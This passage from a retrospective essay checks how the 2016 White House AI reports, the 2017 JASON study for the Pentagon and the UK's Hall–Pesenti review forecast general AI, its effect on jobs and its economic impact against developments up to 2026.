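At 12.5%, the middle of the range for "very unlikely", this gives a break-even point of about 31%.

| Reading of the forecast | Score if general AI comes by 2036 | Score if it doesn't | Expected to beat a coin flip if the true chance is below |
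|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" as 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 27.5% |
| "Very unlikely" as 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.02 | 31% |
| "Very unlikely" as 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 35% |
| "Unlikely" as 32.5% | 0.46 | 0.11 | 41% |

So the October forecast did not need to be exactly right to be useful. If the true chance was 25%, the forecast understated it by half and would still be expected to do better than a coin flip. However, the steady-chance reading of the Müller and Bostrom survey gives 44%, which is above every break-even point in the table. If the more optimistic half of those researchers were right, the forecast would be expected to do worse than a coin flip.

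Of the two White House letters, December's has the better expected score if the true chance was above 22.5%, the midpoint between the two readings. This doesn't show that anyone had foresight, because the change of wording may have been only an edit.

### Three signs that general AI might be approaching

At the workshops and in other meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was getting close. The answers fell into three groups, depending on how the researchers expected the field to reach general AI. These answers are the most useful part of the October report for anyone looking back, because they can be checked before 2036.

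Some researchers expected narrow AI systems to gradually take on broader and less structured tasks, until one system could handle a wide range of them. Their example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. As of late 2026, no one appears to have demonstrated such a robot. Much of this broadening has happened for tasks done on a computer, though AI agents still do badly at open-ended research.

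The house-cleaning robot was a poor example because the officials defined general AI by *cognitive* tasks, and cleaning a house also takes hands that can deal with wet glasses and tangled cables. A machine could match people at every kind of thinking and still fail this test for lack of good hands, so anyone waiting for the robot might get no warning of general AI.

**One method in place of many.** Other researchers thought AI relied on a collection of separate methods and would progress by unifying them. The milestone was a single method that could handle a range of applications that had previously needed several. This has happened. By 2023 GPT-4 could translate, write software and answer questions on most academic subjects, tasks that separate research communities had worked on. Deep learning achieved this more by replacing most of the other methods than by unifying them. The milestone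 has no clear threshold, and one could argue that deep learning had already met it in 2016, when networks of the same basic type led in both image and speech recognition.

**Transfer learning.** The researchers' most common technical answer was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to new ones. The officials imagined a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. General-purpose models do all of these things, usually with no separate training for each. These models were trained on enormous amounts of Chinese, French and Russian, so their skill may owe more to the breadth of their training than to transfer. Even so, the practical result goes beyond what the officials described. Developers also routinely adapt a trained model to a new task with a few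 examples, which is the quicker learning the researchers had in mind.

By 2023, two of the three signs had appeared, along with part of the other. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because the researchers never said how long before general AI the signs would come. But officials who took their own milestones seriously had good reason by then to reconsider "at least decades", 13 years before the 20-year forecast ran out.

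### Who was supposed to watch for them

The October report included three recommendations for monitoring AI progress. It said the subcommittee should monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials on milestones, and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It also said the government should follow progress in other countries, and that companies should keep the government informed of their own progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon.

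It is hard to find out how much of this happened. The administration that made the recommendations had three months left in office. The subcommittee continued after that, and NITRD (2018), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still named it on a page of public comments about updating the government's AI research plan. But this doesn't show whether the subcommittee was monitoring milestones. The officials had asked it only to "consider" reporting to the public, so it could have sent regular reports to the White House without outsiders seeing them. The request to companies was voluntary.

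In 2016, most basic research came from academics and from commercial laboratories that regularly published their findings. The officials warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive, and this has happened. Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 assessment are a clear example.

President Obama also relied on the idea of advance warning. In a 2016 Wired interview, which MIRI quoted at length, he said general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it came over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", he said, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. He added that it might never come.

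Obama's dates run from 2046 to 2066, so it is too early to judge them, and he presented them as other people's estimates. His assumption about warning time looks weaker. Many benchmarks exist, but they have given much less warning than he hoped. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose sharply within six months of the puzzles' release, and experts still disagree about what that means for general AI.

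### What the forecast implied for jobs

The December report, by the Council of Economic Advisers and other White House offices, based its job forecasts on the assumption that general AI was far off. It said that AI could find patterns and make predictions but could not replicate "social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment". It concluded that jobs requiring creativity, general knowledge, social skills or manual dexterity would probably thrive.

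The report's description was accurate for 2016. Its conclusion about jobs is too vague to score, because it gave no date and did not define thriving. But that conclusion rested on limits to AI's "generative intelligence and creativity", and those limits have largely gone. Models now write fluent prose and working software on request. A box in the report headed "The End of Work?" already listed translation, basic writing and even music composition among the tasks at which AI was improving.

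The council also used outside researchers' estimates to work out whose jobs were most exposed. These ranged from 9% of jobs at risk to 47%, partly because the lower figure came from looking at individual tasks and the higher one from whole occupations. Using the higher estimate, the council calculated that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4% of those paying more than $40. But the models of 2026 are strongest at programming and mathematics, which are mostly well-paid work, so this ranking no longer follows from what the machines can do. This doesn't show that well-paid workers will lose their jobs, because a tool that does part of a job can also make the worker more valuable.

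A more modest prediction in the report, that automation would affect drivers before housecleaners, has held up better. The report said that both jobs seemed to need a machine that could find its way through a complicated space, but that "clean the house" is a much less specific instruction than "go to this address". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, while household robots lag far behind. The report also estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. It warned that this might take decades, so it is too early to judge that estimate.

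The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a summary for the public, was also franker about its uncertainty than the October committee. It said that the evidence did not allow specific predictions and that policymakers should prepare for a range of outcomes, from AI having no large new effects on the economy to many more workers needing help and retraining. This advice doesn't depend on guessing the date of general AI correctly, and it has aged better than the forecast in the report's opening letter.

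### The claim that the right policies were the same either way

The October committee also tried to give advice that did not depend on its forecast. It said fears of superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy" because the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

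If the same policies are best whether or not a danger is real, a government does not need to estimate how likely the danger is. Being wrong about the date of general AI would then not lead it to choose the wrong policies. This logic is sound, but the argument depends on whether the best policies really were the same in both cases.

People who disagreed completely about the danger of general AI gave similar advice about regulation. Soares, whose institute existed largely because of fears about that danger, recommended against broad regulation because AI's future was so uncertain and it could do so much good soon. He asked for technical research on safety and control instead. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting human interruption. The Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with long-term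 risk, also wanted more money for research. The Niskanen Center, which thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction, wanted the government to avoid endangering the technology's progress.

When the report came out, MIRI called it "very promising", described its recommendations on general AI as reasonable, and did not object to the forecast. This is good evidence that the committee had not dismissed the main demands of people worried about general AI. But MIRI also had its own reasons to be pleased, since the White House had taken MIRI's subject seriously and cited one of its papers.

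The argument is weaker on research spending. Both sides could support some research into controlling advanced AI, but the right amount depends on how likely the danger is and how soon it might arrive. A government that expects general AI in 15 years should spend far more on this research than one that expects it in 100. The committee recommended a steady increase in basic and long-term AI research without saying how much should go to safety.

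It is weaker still on how fast AI should develop. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the committee saw a strong case for spending more. It quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, who said his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough" of it. Faster progress would bring benefits, but if the fears were justified, it would also leave less time to make the technology safe. Soares had asked policymakers to encourage developers to cooperate rather than race each other, a concern that makes much more sense if advanced AI is dangerous.

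In November, Bill Hibbard, who had argued for democratic control of AI in a 2002 book, published a short dissent titled *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He complained that the officials had relayed a comparison between AI and mobile computing, when he thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were underestimating AI and wanted to avoid alarming the public, but he gave no evidence for this.

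His policy argument was better. The committee had asked for transparency mainly where state and local governments used federal money to buy systems that make important decisions about people. Hibbard wanted the public to have the right to know the purpose and workings of *all* advanced AI systems, and he wanted the government to search for powerful ones as it searches for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Nobody would build detection systems like that for a technology on the scale of the mobile phone, but someone who believed Hibbard's account of the stakes would want to start early, because they take years to set up.

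Hibbard's predictions have a mixed record. He expected companies to build machines that converse as well as people do, and he worried about what would happen once people made them constant companions. Much of that has happened with chatbots. He also said AI would leave many people unemployed in the near term and eventually do every job better and more cheaply than humans. The near-term claim is too vague to score, and the long-term one is still open. He predicted what using the technology would be like more accurately than the committee did, but we can't say he beat its forecast because he gave no dates.

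The claim that policy should be the same whether or not the danger is real is too vague to judge firmly, because "almost exactly" allows exceptions and the "near-to-medium term" has no end date. It was reasonable for regulation in 2016, but much less so for the speed of research and for preparations that take a long time. By 2026, when AI companies faced calls for a slowdown, people's views of the danger clearly affected which policies they wanted.

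The December report already described a case that October's argument could not cover. It said that most of its proposals, such as better schooling and stronger unemployment insurance, would be worth adopting with or without AI. But in "The End of Work?" it considered whether machines might greatly reduce the need for human labour. Society might then need a way to share out resources other than paying people to work, which would fundamentally change how economies are organised. The report called this scenario speculative and proposed no policy for it.

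## The 2017 JASON study for the Pentagon: four questions about general AI

In January 2017, three months after the White House forecast, JASON gave the Pentagon its own view of general AI. JASON is a group of independent scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, mostly on defence. Most of its 30 to 60 members are physicists, and the members choose new ones themselves. Many of its reports are secret, but *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is public. Most of the report explains deep learning to readers who know some mathematics but have no background in AI.

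The office of Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, sponsored the study. It had a practical reason to ask about general AI, because robots worked reasonably well in well-specified settings but badly in the open, uncertain ones where soldiers fight. The statement of work, which set the panel's task, concluded that the Pentagon needed "the science base for general machine intelligence", so general AI was within JASON's remit.

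Seventeen people briefed the panel on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine came from universities and seven from the Pentagon, its research agencies and the National Science Foundation. Peter Norvig of Google was the only one from industry. Several spoke directly about general AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and John Laird of Michigan, who builds programs modelled on human thinking. No one from DeepMind or OpenAI, two laboratories whose stated aim was general AI, was on the list of speakers. The panel saw only unclassified research, so it could not judge any secret military work.

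### The questions and the answers

The panel described the Pentagon's four questions as yes-or-no questions, though it gave a plain "no" to only one part of one of them.

| Question, in brief | JASON's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way happened? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress is still specific to each domain | Borne out on how systems worked in 2016; still open on the breakthroughs |
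| 2. Can researchers create elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in open, uncertain settings? | Deep learning works in some such settings, notably city driving, but not through elements of general intelligence | Too vague to score |
| 3a. Does the neuroscience of social thinking show how to build systems that users trust? | No | Borne out |
| 3b. Does it show how to build systems that represent users' goals, plans and perspective? | There is "considerable potential" | Too vague to score |
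| 4. Can people trust AI agents, and verify that they do what people want? | Verification is "immature" | Borne out |

The first answer was a fair description of 2016, when a network that recognised animals could not also translate Russian. JASON's second answer, that the necessary breakthroughs had not yet happened, is harder to judge. Researchers already had deep networks, a good method for training them, and fast chips. If general AI eventually develops from today's general-purpose models, the most important breakthrough had arguably happened by 2012, and the second answer will look wrong.

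In wording that question, the Pentagon also assumed a particular route to general AI. It asked about "tools for knowledge engineering" and architectures for organising what a machine had learned, which is the vocabulary of 1980s expert systems. Developers of general-purpose models don't organise knowledge this way. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of numerical weights, and the model uses the same weights for every task. Although JASON could truthfully say that the framework the Pentagon described did not exist, general abilities could still develop without it.

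The second question can't be scored because neither side defined an "element" of general intelligence. The third had a flaw similar to the first's because it assumed machines would need brain science to win people's trust. Many people now confide in chatbots, whose developers relied on large amounts of text and users' ratings of answers.

### "No present signs" of a revolution

JASON gave no date for general AI, so there is no dated forecast to check. It described a revolution in AI but saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". Some readers took this for a much bolder claim than the panel had made. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented a statement about current research as a prediction. Steven Aftergood, who first publicised the study for the Federation of American Scientists, said that sentient machines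 "may be permanently in the realm of fiction".

The sentence was right about the state of AGI research as the panel defined it. This was a small area of AI, measured by researchers or money, that sought general cognitive abilities, and no revolution was under way in programs like Laird's. But the general abilities of 2026 models came from deep learning, which the panel thought "may impact AGI only modestly". Because the panel wrote "may", that claim can't be firmly judged wrong, but deep learning is the main reason anyone now argues about whether general AI has arrived. The panel had looked for signs of general AI mainly among the people who used that name for their work.

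The panel had good historical reasons to be wary of apparent signs of general AI. In 1997 the New York Times suggested that when a computer beat a human champion at the board game Go, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo did this in 2016 by combining neural networks with a very fast search through possible moves. JASON saw no breakthrough in general thinking in that win, just as there had been none when a computer beat the world chess champion. JASON was right about both games, but an observer who applied this lesson too broadly would treat every new success as another special case and recognise general AI very late.

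The panel also relied on a consensus for which it cited no survey, writing that "to most computer scientists" the claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed". It quoted Stanford's AI100 panel, which had found no imminent threat. However, two of JASON's own briefers, Russell and Norvig, had signed the 2015 open letter on AI that JASON discussed in the same passage. Their signatures show that some experts in the field were concerned about where AI was heading, but not that Russell or Norvig expected a catastrophe. The letter was milder than the warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that JASON quoted beside it.

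JASON judged the military machines of the day more accurately. Its examples were an unmanned jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, a 130-foot unmanned ship for tracking submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a spoken password and shoot people who got it wrong. The panel judged these "in no sense a step" towards autonomy as AGI researchers meant it, because none could set its own goals and all only followed complicated rules in response to complicated inputs. That judgment has held up, since general-purpose models do not obviously derive from any of the three machines.

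However, the argument depended on a definition of general AI that involved setting goals. Elsewhere the panel defined AGI as the ability to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". A machine that did every office job perfectly, but only when asked, would meet the second definition but not the first.

### Will person B tip the accordionist?

JASON used a photograph supplied by the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik to show what vision software could do in 2016. A program could pick out the pixels that made up person A, work out the likely posture of person B in three dimensions, connect person C with the accordion C was playing, and reconstruct a partly hidden bench. But JASON judged that no machine could yet answer or discuss the question "Will person B put some money into Person C's tip ..."

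A person needs knowledge that isn't in the picture to answer this sensibly. Musicians in public places often play for tips, and an open bag beside one is probably there to collect them. People about to give money tend to slow down, look at the player and reach for a pocket. The viewer has to connect these facts with person B's posture, distance and direction. Even then the viewer can't be certain, because the question is about what happens next, so a good reply would say what seems likely and why.

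The panel was right that machines could not do this in 2016, and if anything it overrated them. It reported that the error rate for computer captioning had fallen from 25% to about 3%, but those figures are for the easier task of picking the right label for a picture from a fixed list. Writing a sentence about a picture is harder, and discussing the intentions of the people in it is harder still.

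But JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that a data set covering enough human activities would let deep learning "plausibly discuss" the question about the tip bag. That judgment has held up. In March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 answering questions about photographs, and it opened the feature to users that September. General-purpose models now routinely discuss scenes like this one. They sometimes misread the picture, but the panel had asked only for plausible discussion.

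Some people who agreed with the study made much less careful claims. Andrew Owen Martin, a technical analyst and secretary of a British AI society, told Motherboard that any interesting part of human experience was too poorly defined for either of the main methods in AI. He concluded that there was no reason to think these methods would ever match human learning. Street tipping is also poorly defined, but nobody had to define it for the models. JASON itself saw "no clear, bright line" between the vision software of 2016 and abilities that might need general intelligence, whereas the White House officials had seen a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI.

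### How developers got around labelled data

The standard method in 2016 relied on a large set of examples that people had labelled with the correct output, such as a photograph labelled "panda". ImageNet, the best-known collection, had 1.2 million labelled images. JASON called the lack of such data "perhaps the biggest obstacle" to using deep learning, and found that other techniques could replace labels only "in special cases".

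It described several of those techniques. Engineers could train a network on ImageNet, freeze most of it, and retrain the last layers on a small set of their pictures. They could also enlarge a small set by altering each image. Combining five crops, two mirrorings, five warps, five exposures and five colour settings turns one picture into 1,250. In reinforcement learning, a program generates its own data by trying actions and seeing how they affect a score. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so, as the panel put it, "any dataset is a labeled data set".

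Two pages later the panel explained how to train a network on sentences by having it read one word at a time, with the next word as the correct output. It noted that such a network could then translate a sentence or answer questions about it. The panel did not connect this training method with its remark about autoencoders, even though using the next word as the label means that all existing text is already labelled.

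In self-supervised training, the data themselves supply the correct answers. For example, given the sentence "The accordionist left her bag open for tips," a model reads everything up to the last word and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability. If it gives "tips" a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is 4.6 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.7 at *p* = 0.5. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words. To keep improving, the model has to learn grammar and a great many facts, including that musicians leave bags open to collect tips.

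OpenAI trained GPT-3 in this way in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For images, developers used the text that people had already put beside pictures on the web. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, learned to match text to images from 400 million of these image-text pairs. The web already contained much of the data set of human activities that JASON imagined, so nobody had to commission it.

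The other change was in the networks themselves. The panel had described recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of a sentence from each word to the next. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so training can't make full use of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In June 2017, five months after the study came out, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, a type of network that processes all the words of a passage together during training.

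For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To decide how much word *j* should affect its treatment of word *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* by the key of *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It divides the sum by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists, to get a score *s*ᵢⱼ. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

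*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

The new representation of word *i* is the average of all the values *v*ⱼ, weighted by *w*ᵢⱼ. Suppose "her" scores 2 against "accordionist" and 0 against two other words. The weights are then about 79%, 11% and 11%, so the network treats "her" mainly as a reference to the accordionist. Training sets the numbers that produce these scores, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns. Developers later cut photographs into small squares and processed each square much like a word. A model can then link the word "bag" in a question to the part of the picture that shows the bag.

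The JASON study had a short section on attention, but it covered only images. In the systems it described, a simple network finds the promising regions of a picture and a more complex one examines only those regions, which saves computing time. The panel could not have known about a paper that did not exist yet, but the study also missed important public work on attention between words, which researchers had used for translation since 2014 and Google was building into its translation service in 2016.

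The panel was therefore right that deep learning depended on labelled data in 2016, and it was careful to say "today". But the claim has not held as a lasting limit. Developers still use labels, in the form of human ratings, to make trained models more helpful, and the panel's advice that the Pentagon should label its own data made sense for military images that rarely appear on the web. The older view of AI's dependence on labels lasted for years in defence research. Slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), for a study that covered "Narrow AI not General AI", still sorted the uses of AI by how much labelled data each one had.

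### The cost of research

The panel found that, increasingly, only large organisations with big data sets and many GPUs could do cutting-edge AI research. This has proved true to a greater extent than one would have expected from the panel's figures.

According to JASON, researchers in 2016 kept their networks small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. Training took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. The panel also pointed out that doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. For language models, a common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, which gives

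6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³

That is about 300 times the top of JASON's range. One GPU running at the speed the panel assumed would have needed about 1,000 years.

The transformer's inventors trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs, well within the panel's limits, so a university laboratory with the same idea could have done it. Training became very expensive later, when companies discovered how much the models improved with more computing and data. JASON had reported that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, could spread training efficiently over 128 GPUs. Dario Amodei, listed first on the paper JASON cited, later co-founded Anthropic, one of the few organisations that can afford to train a leading model.

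### Reliability, and the two forecasts for driverless vehicles

JASON devoted a chapter to what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. It borrowed a three-stage scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw. A technology starts as a craft, then becomes a commercial product while people still work largely by trial and error, and finally becomes professional engineering. The panel put deep learning early in the second stage.

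In its main example, a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 58% confidence. Researchers then added a pattern too faint for people to see, and the network identified the result as a gibbon with 99% confidence. This works because many tiny changes add up. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by one unit, up or down as needed, increases the network's score for "gibbon" by *m*. Changing every number by only 0.007 in the right direction then increases the score by 0.007 × 3,000,000 × *m*, or 21,000*m*.

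The panel argued that this weakness might be built into deep learning. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, so no one can work out how it will respond to every possible input. Armed forces often can't accept the occasional bizarre mistakes that commercial users might put up with. JASON warned that many military uses required a system to meet the whole of a need, rather than the 80% that was sometimes enough for a business.

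This judgment has held up very well. Reliability is still the main complaint about AI agents in 2026, and attackers still find inputs that make models misbehave. The Pentagon is still working out how to test the models it uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, report that the annual defence policy act for 2026 orders it to develop a standard framework for assessing them. The deadline for assessing major systems is 2028, 11 years after JASON called verification immature, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

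The panel did not apply its own warning consistently. In its summary, it claimed that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that they were "limited less by technology than by policy". More than fifty pages later, it used driverless military vehicles as an example of how hard the technology was. It predicted at least a decade of challenging work and said civilian cars were only then becoming acceptable "in benign environments". It asked how a car should choose between old and new lane markings after roadworks, and what a convoy following one human driver should do if a traffic light changed after only some of its vehicles had passed.

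Events have contradicted the first claim. Arizona welcomed tests of driverless cars from 2015, but Waymo, Google's sister company, did not offer the general public rides without a safety driver there until October 2020, and then only around Phoenix. The technology still needed years of work, even in a state with few legal obstacles. The forecast of at least a decade for military vehicles remains open until January 2027, but it looks much better, because even civilian driverless taxis took most of that time to spread to several American cities.

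### Why the panel expected hybrids

JASON doubted that deep learning was "the only or final answer" and thought it would more likely become a building block in hybrid systems. Its leading example was AlphaGo, which used neural networks to judge positions and a conventional search to look ahead.

Programs with built-in human knowledge also impressed the panel. One of them, by Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, could learn a letter of an invented alphabet from a single example. The programmers had given it a model of handwriting in which a writer picks a number of strokes, then their shapes, then their positions. Given a new letter, the program inferred which strokes had probably produced it, and could then draw convincing variations. A similar program for monitoring nuclear tests had a model of what natural earthquakes look like. Its designers expected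 it to reduce missed explosions by about 60%.

This part of the forecast was wrong about general abilities. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had given it a model of those tasks. It needed few examples because it had already trained on a vast amount of text, whereas people had supplied the structure that let Tenenbaum's program learn from little data.

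The best AI agents of 2026 are hybrids in the panel's loose sense of the word, which included two neural networks trained against each other and would cover almost any large system. They run programs, search the web and use software that manages their notes, and the choice of that software made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. A defender of the panel could also point to developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, which JASON had picked out as an area of rapid progress. But most of today's agents don't fit the panel's clearest description of a hybrid, in which other components supervised the network, because their networks make the decisions and use the other components as tools.

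The panel expected hybrids because neural networks were unreliable, and it argued that engineers should surround them with parts they could check. That was good advice for anyone building a weapon, but AI companies had less reason to follow it. The panel had noted that believers in deep learning thought an approximate answer was usually good enough. Customers largely agreed, so companies could keep making the networks larger without first making them reliable. JASON was right that unreliability was deep learning's greatest engineering weakness, but it gave that weakness too much weight when predicting where the research would go.

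The study did better when it listed methods that were "not poised to leap forward". These included capturing expert judgment in rules and copying the way human minds work, an approach some of its briefers favoured. None has produced a comparable advance since. The panel sensibly added that neural networks had once been neglected too.

### Whether "modest" followed from the evidence

JASON recommended that the Pentagon's spending on AGI research be "modest", because AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". It thought using AI to assist people was much more promising. It noted that none of the Pentagon's main plans for AI, such as faster-than-human reactions and cooperation between manned and unmanned vehicles, depended on AGI.

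The advice was reasonable for research labelled AGI. A large programme of the kind described in the statement of work would probably have funded knowledge engineering and models of human thought. The panel's first recommendation, to follow and invest in the fastest-moving areas of AI, was better preparation for general AI than a separate AGI budget would have been, because those areas included deep learning.

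JASON's reasoning was weaker than its advice. Slow progress alone is a poor reason not to fund a field, since progress can be slow because few people work on it. The history of neural networks, which JASON recounted at length, supports spending small amounts on several neglected ideas. The panel also called it self-evident that general AI would matter to the Pentagon if it advanced significantly, but did not suggest how officials should recognise such an advance or respond to it. The White House committee had at least asked researchers for milestones. The panel's recommendation of "modest" funding is too vague to score because it named no sum.

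It is hard to tell what difference the advice made. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that officials read and carefully consider all JASON's recommendations, while Aftergood called them "purely advisory". Two years later the Pentagon nearly ended the panel, which could have told it how the judgments of 2017 were ageing. In March 2019 it cancelled the competition for the contract that let any government agency commission a JASON study, and Aftergood reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019) that even insiders did not know why. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reported that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in with a contract that kept JASON going until January 2020.

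Congress eventually decided that the Pentagon should plan for general AI. In a bill before the U.S. Senate (2025), Mike Rounds proposed an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee at the department. The version that became law in December 2025 calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must be set up by 1 April 2026 and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its members must forecast how AI will develop and plan for AGI, but Lawfare points out that the law does not define AGI. They will have to decide, as JASON never did, whether it means a machine that can do any intellectual task or one that sets its own goals.

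## The Hall–Pesenti review of 2017 and the British reports around it

In March 2017 British ministers commissioned Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti to advise on how AI could "best thrive and grow in the UK", and wanted the answer for industrial policy. The ministers asked them nothing about general AI, unlike the Pentagon, which put four questions about it to JASON. Hall was a professor of computer science at Southampton. Pesenti ran the technology division of BenevolentAI, a London company that uses AI to look for new drugs.

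In *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, Hall and Pesenti (2017) made 18 recommendations on skills, data, research and the adoption of AI, none of which mentions general AI. Hall and Pesenti used "AI" as an umbrella term for a family of related techniques, a definition precise enough for deciding how many students to train.

The UK government's announcement, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), gives examples of what ministers had in mind: a health adviser on a phone, a bank's customer-service chatbot, a teaching platform, software for lawyers and driverless cars. Each was a separate product for one kind of work, and most came from different companies. In 2026 a single general-purpose model can answer medical questions, teach algebra and draft a contract. The plan for growing the industry assumed that AI would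 always come as separate products, but the announcement never claimed this, so it isn't a failed forecast.

### Where the £630 billion came from

Ministers said the proposals would help "unlock £630 billion for the UK economy". The announcement gave no date or source for the figure. It was a projection for 2035 that Hall and Pesenti had taken from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services.

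*Why Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Growth* (2016), by Accenture and Frontier Economics, modelled twelve rich economies in 2035, with and without widespread use of AI. The model treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. In it, AI raised output by automating tasks, making existing workers and equipment more productive, and encouraging innovation elsewhere. For Britain, the modelled effect of AI was to raise annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9% and add $814 billion (about £630 billion) to the economy.

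It is easy to misread this as a total for the whole period up to 2035. Some rough arithmetic suggests that it is the extra output in 2035 alone. The British economy produced about £1.8 trillion in 2016. Over 19 years, the two growth rates give

£1.8 trillion × 1.025¹⁹ ≈ £2.9 trillion

£1.8 trillion × 1.039¹⁹ ≈ £3.7 trillion

The gap in the final year is a little over £800 billion. Accenture's £630 billion is smaller, as one would expect if the boost to growth built up gradually.

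So far the British economy has grown more slowly than even Accenture's projection without AI. Growth of 2.5% a year would have made it 25% larger by 2025 than in 2016, but it was only about 11% larger. Accenture's two figures imply a total of about £3.5 trillion for 2035, in 2016 prices. To reach that, the economy would now have to grow by nearly 6% a year for ten years.

Most of that shortfall has nothing to do with AI, since the pandemic and Brexit came in between. Accenture's claim was about the difference that AI would make, and no one will ever observe a Britain of 2035 without AI. It is still unclear whether the claim was right, and it may remain unclear in 2035. Business groups don't think the gains have arrived. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), by the CBI, the main British employers' organisation, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, says the gains depend on AI spreading to firms of every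 size, and calls reaching them "a matter of execution".

The estimate also depended on who made it. PwC, another consultancy, calculated in June 2017 that AI could make British output about 10% higher in 2030. Accenture's figure works out at about 22% in 2035. The five extra years explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

An economic estimate for 2035 also depends on whether general AI will exist by then. In the survey the White House cited in 2016, half the researchers put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 50% or more. A 50% chance by 2040 implies about 42% by 2035, if the chance is the same every year. Machines that could do all human intellectual work would presumably add more than 1.4 percentage points to growth, although some economists think physical bottlenecks would limit the gains. Accenture's estimate therefore makes most sense if general AI doesn't arrive by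 2035, or arrives too late to matter much. Hall and Pesenti relied on that assumption when they used the estimate, whether or not they shared it.

### What became of the recommendations

The government accepted most of the advice and in April 2018 announced an AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion in public and private money. The main proposals fared as follows.

| Recommendation | What happened |
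|---|---|
| At least 200 more PhD places in AI | In 2019 the government funded 16 training centres for about 1,000 students over five years |
| An industry-funded master's programme, starting with 300 students | Companies agreed to fund up to 200 places |
| The Alan Turing Institute to become the national institute for AI | The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 |
| An AI Council to advise ministers | It started work in 2019, and the government closed it in 2023 |
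| A guide to explaining decisions made with AI | The data protection regulator and the Turing Institute published one in 2020 |
| "Data trusts" for sharing data | Three pilots in 2019, but no lasting national programme |
| A right to mine published research for data if one may read it | Ministers proposed a wider right in 2022 and dropped it in 2023, after creative industries objected |
| Joint negotiation for researchers' computing capacity | Britain was still badly short of it in 2023 |

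This is a respectable record for a commissioned review, and it is strongest on skills. Britain had good reason to start with skills. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by a House of Lords committee, includes a history of the Alvey programme of the 1980s, the government's previous big attempt to build up the field. Alvey spent £350 million over four years, including £200 million of public money. It failed in its main aim of making British computing firms more competitive, and small firms in the programme struggled to find staff. Its director later thought it had spent too much on research and too little on turning the results into products. Hall and Pesenti avoided that mistake by emphasising training and customers for AI.

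Training specialists did not solve the wider problem of retraining workers. In December 2020 another Lords committee followed up the 2018 report and found that the government's retraining efforts did not match the scale of the challenge.

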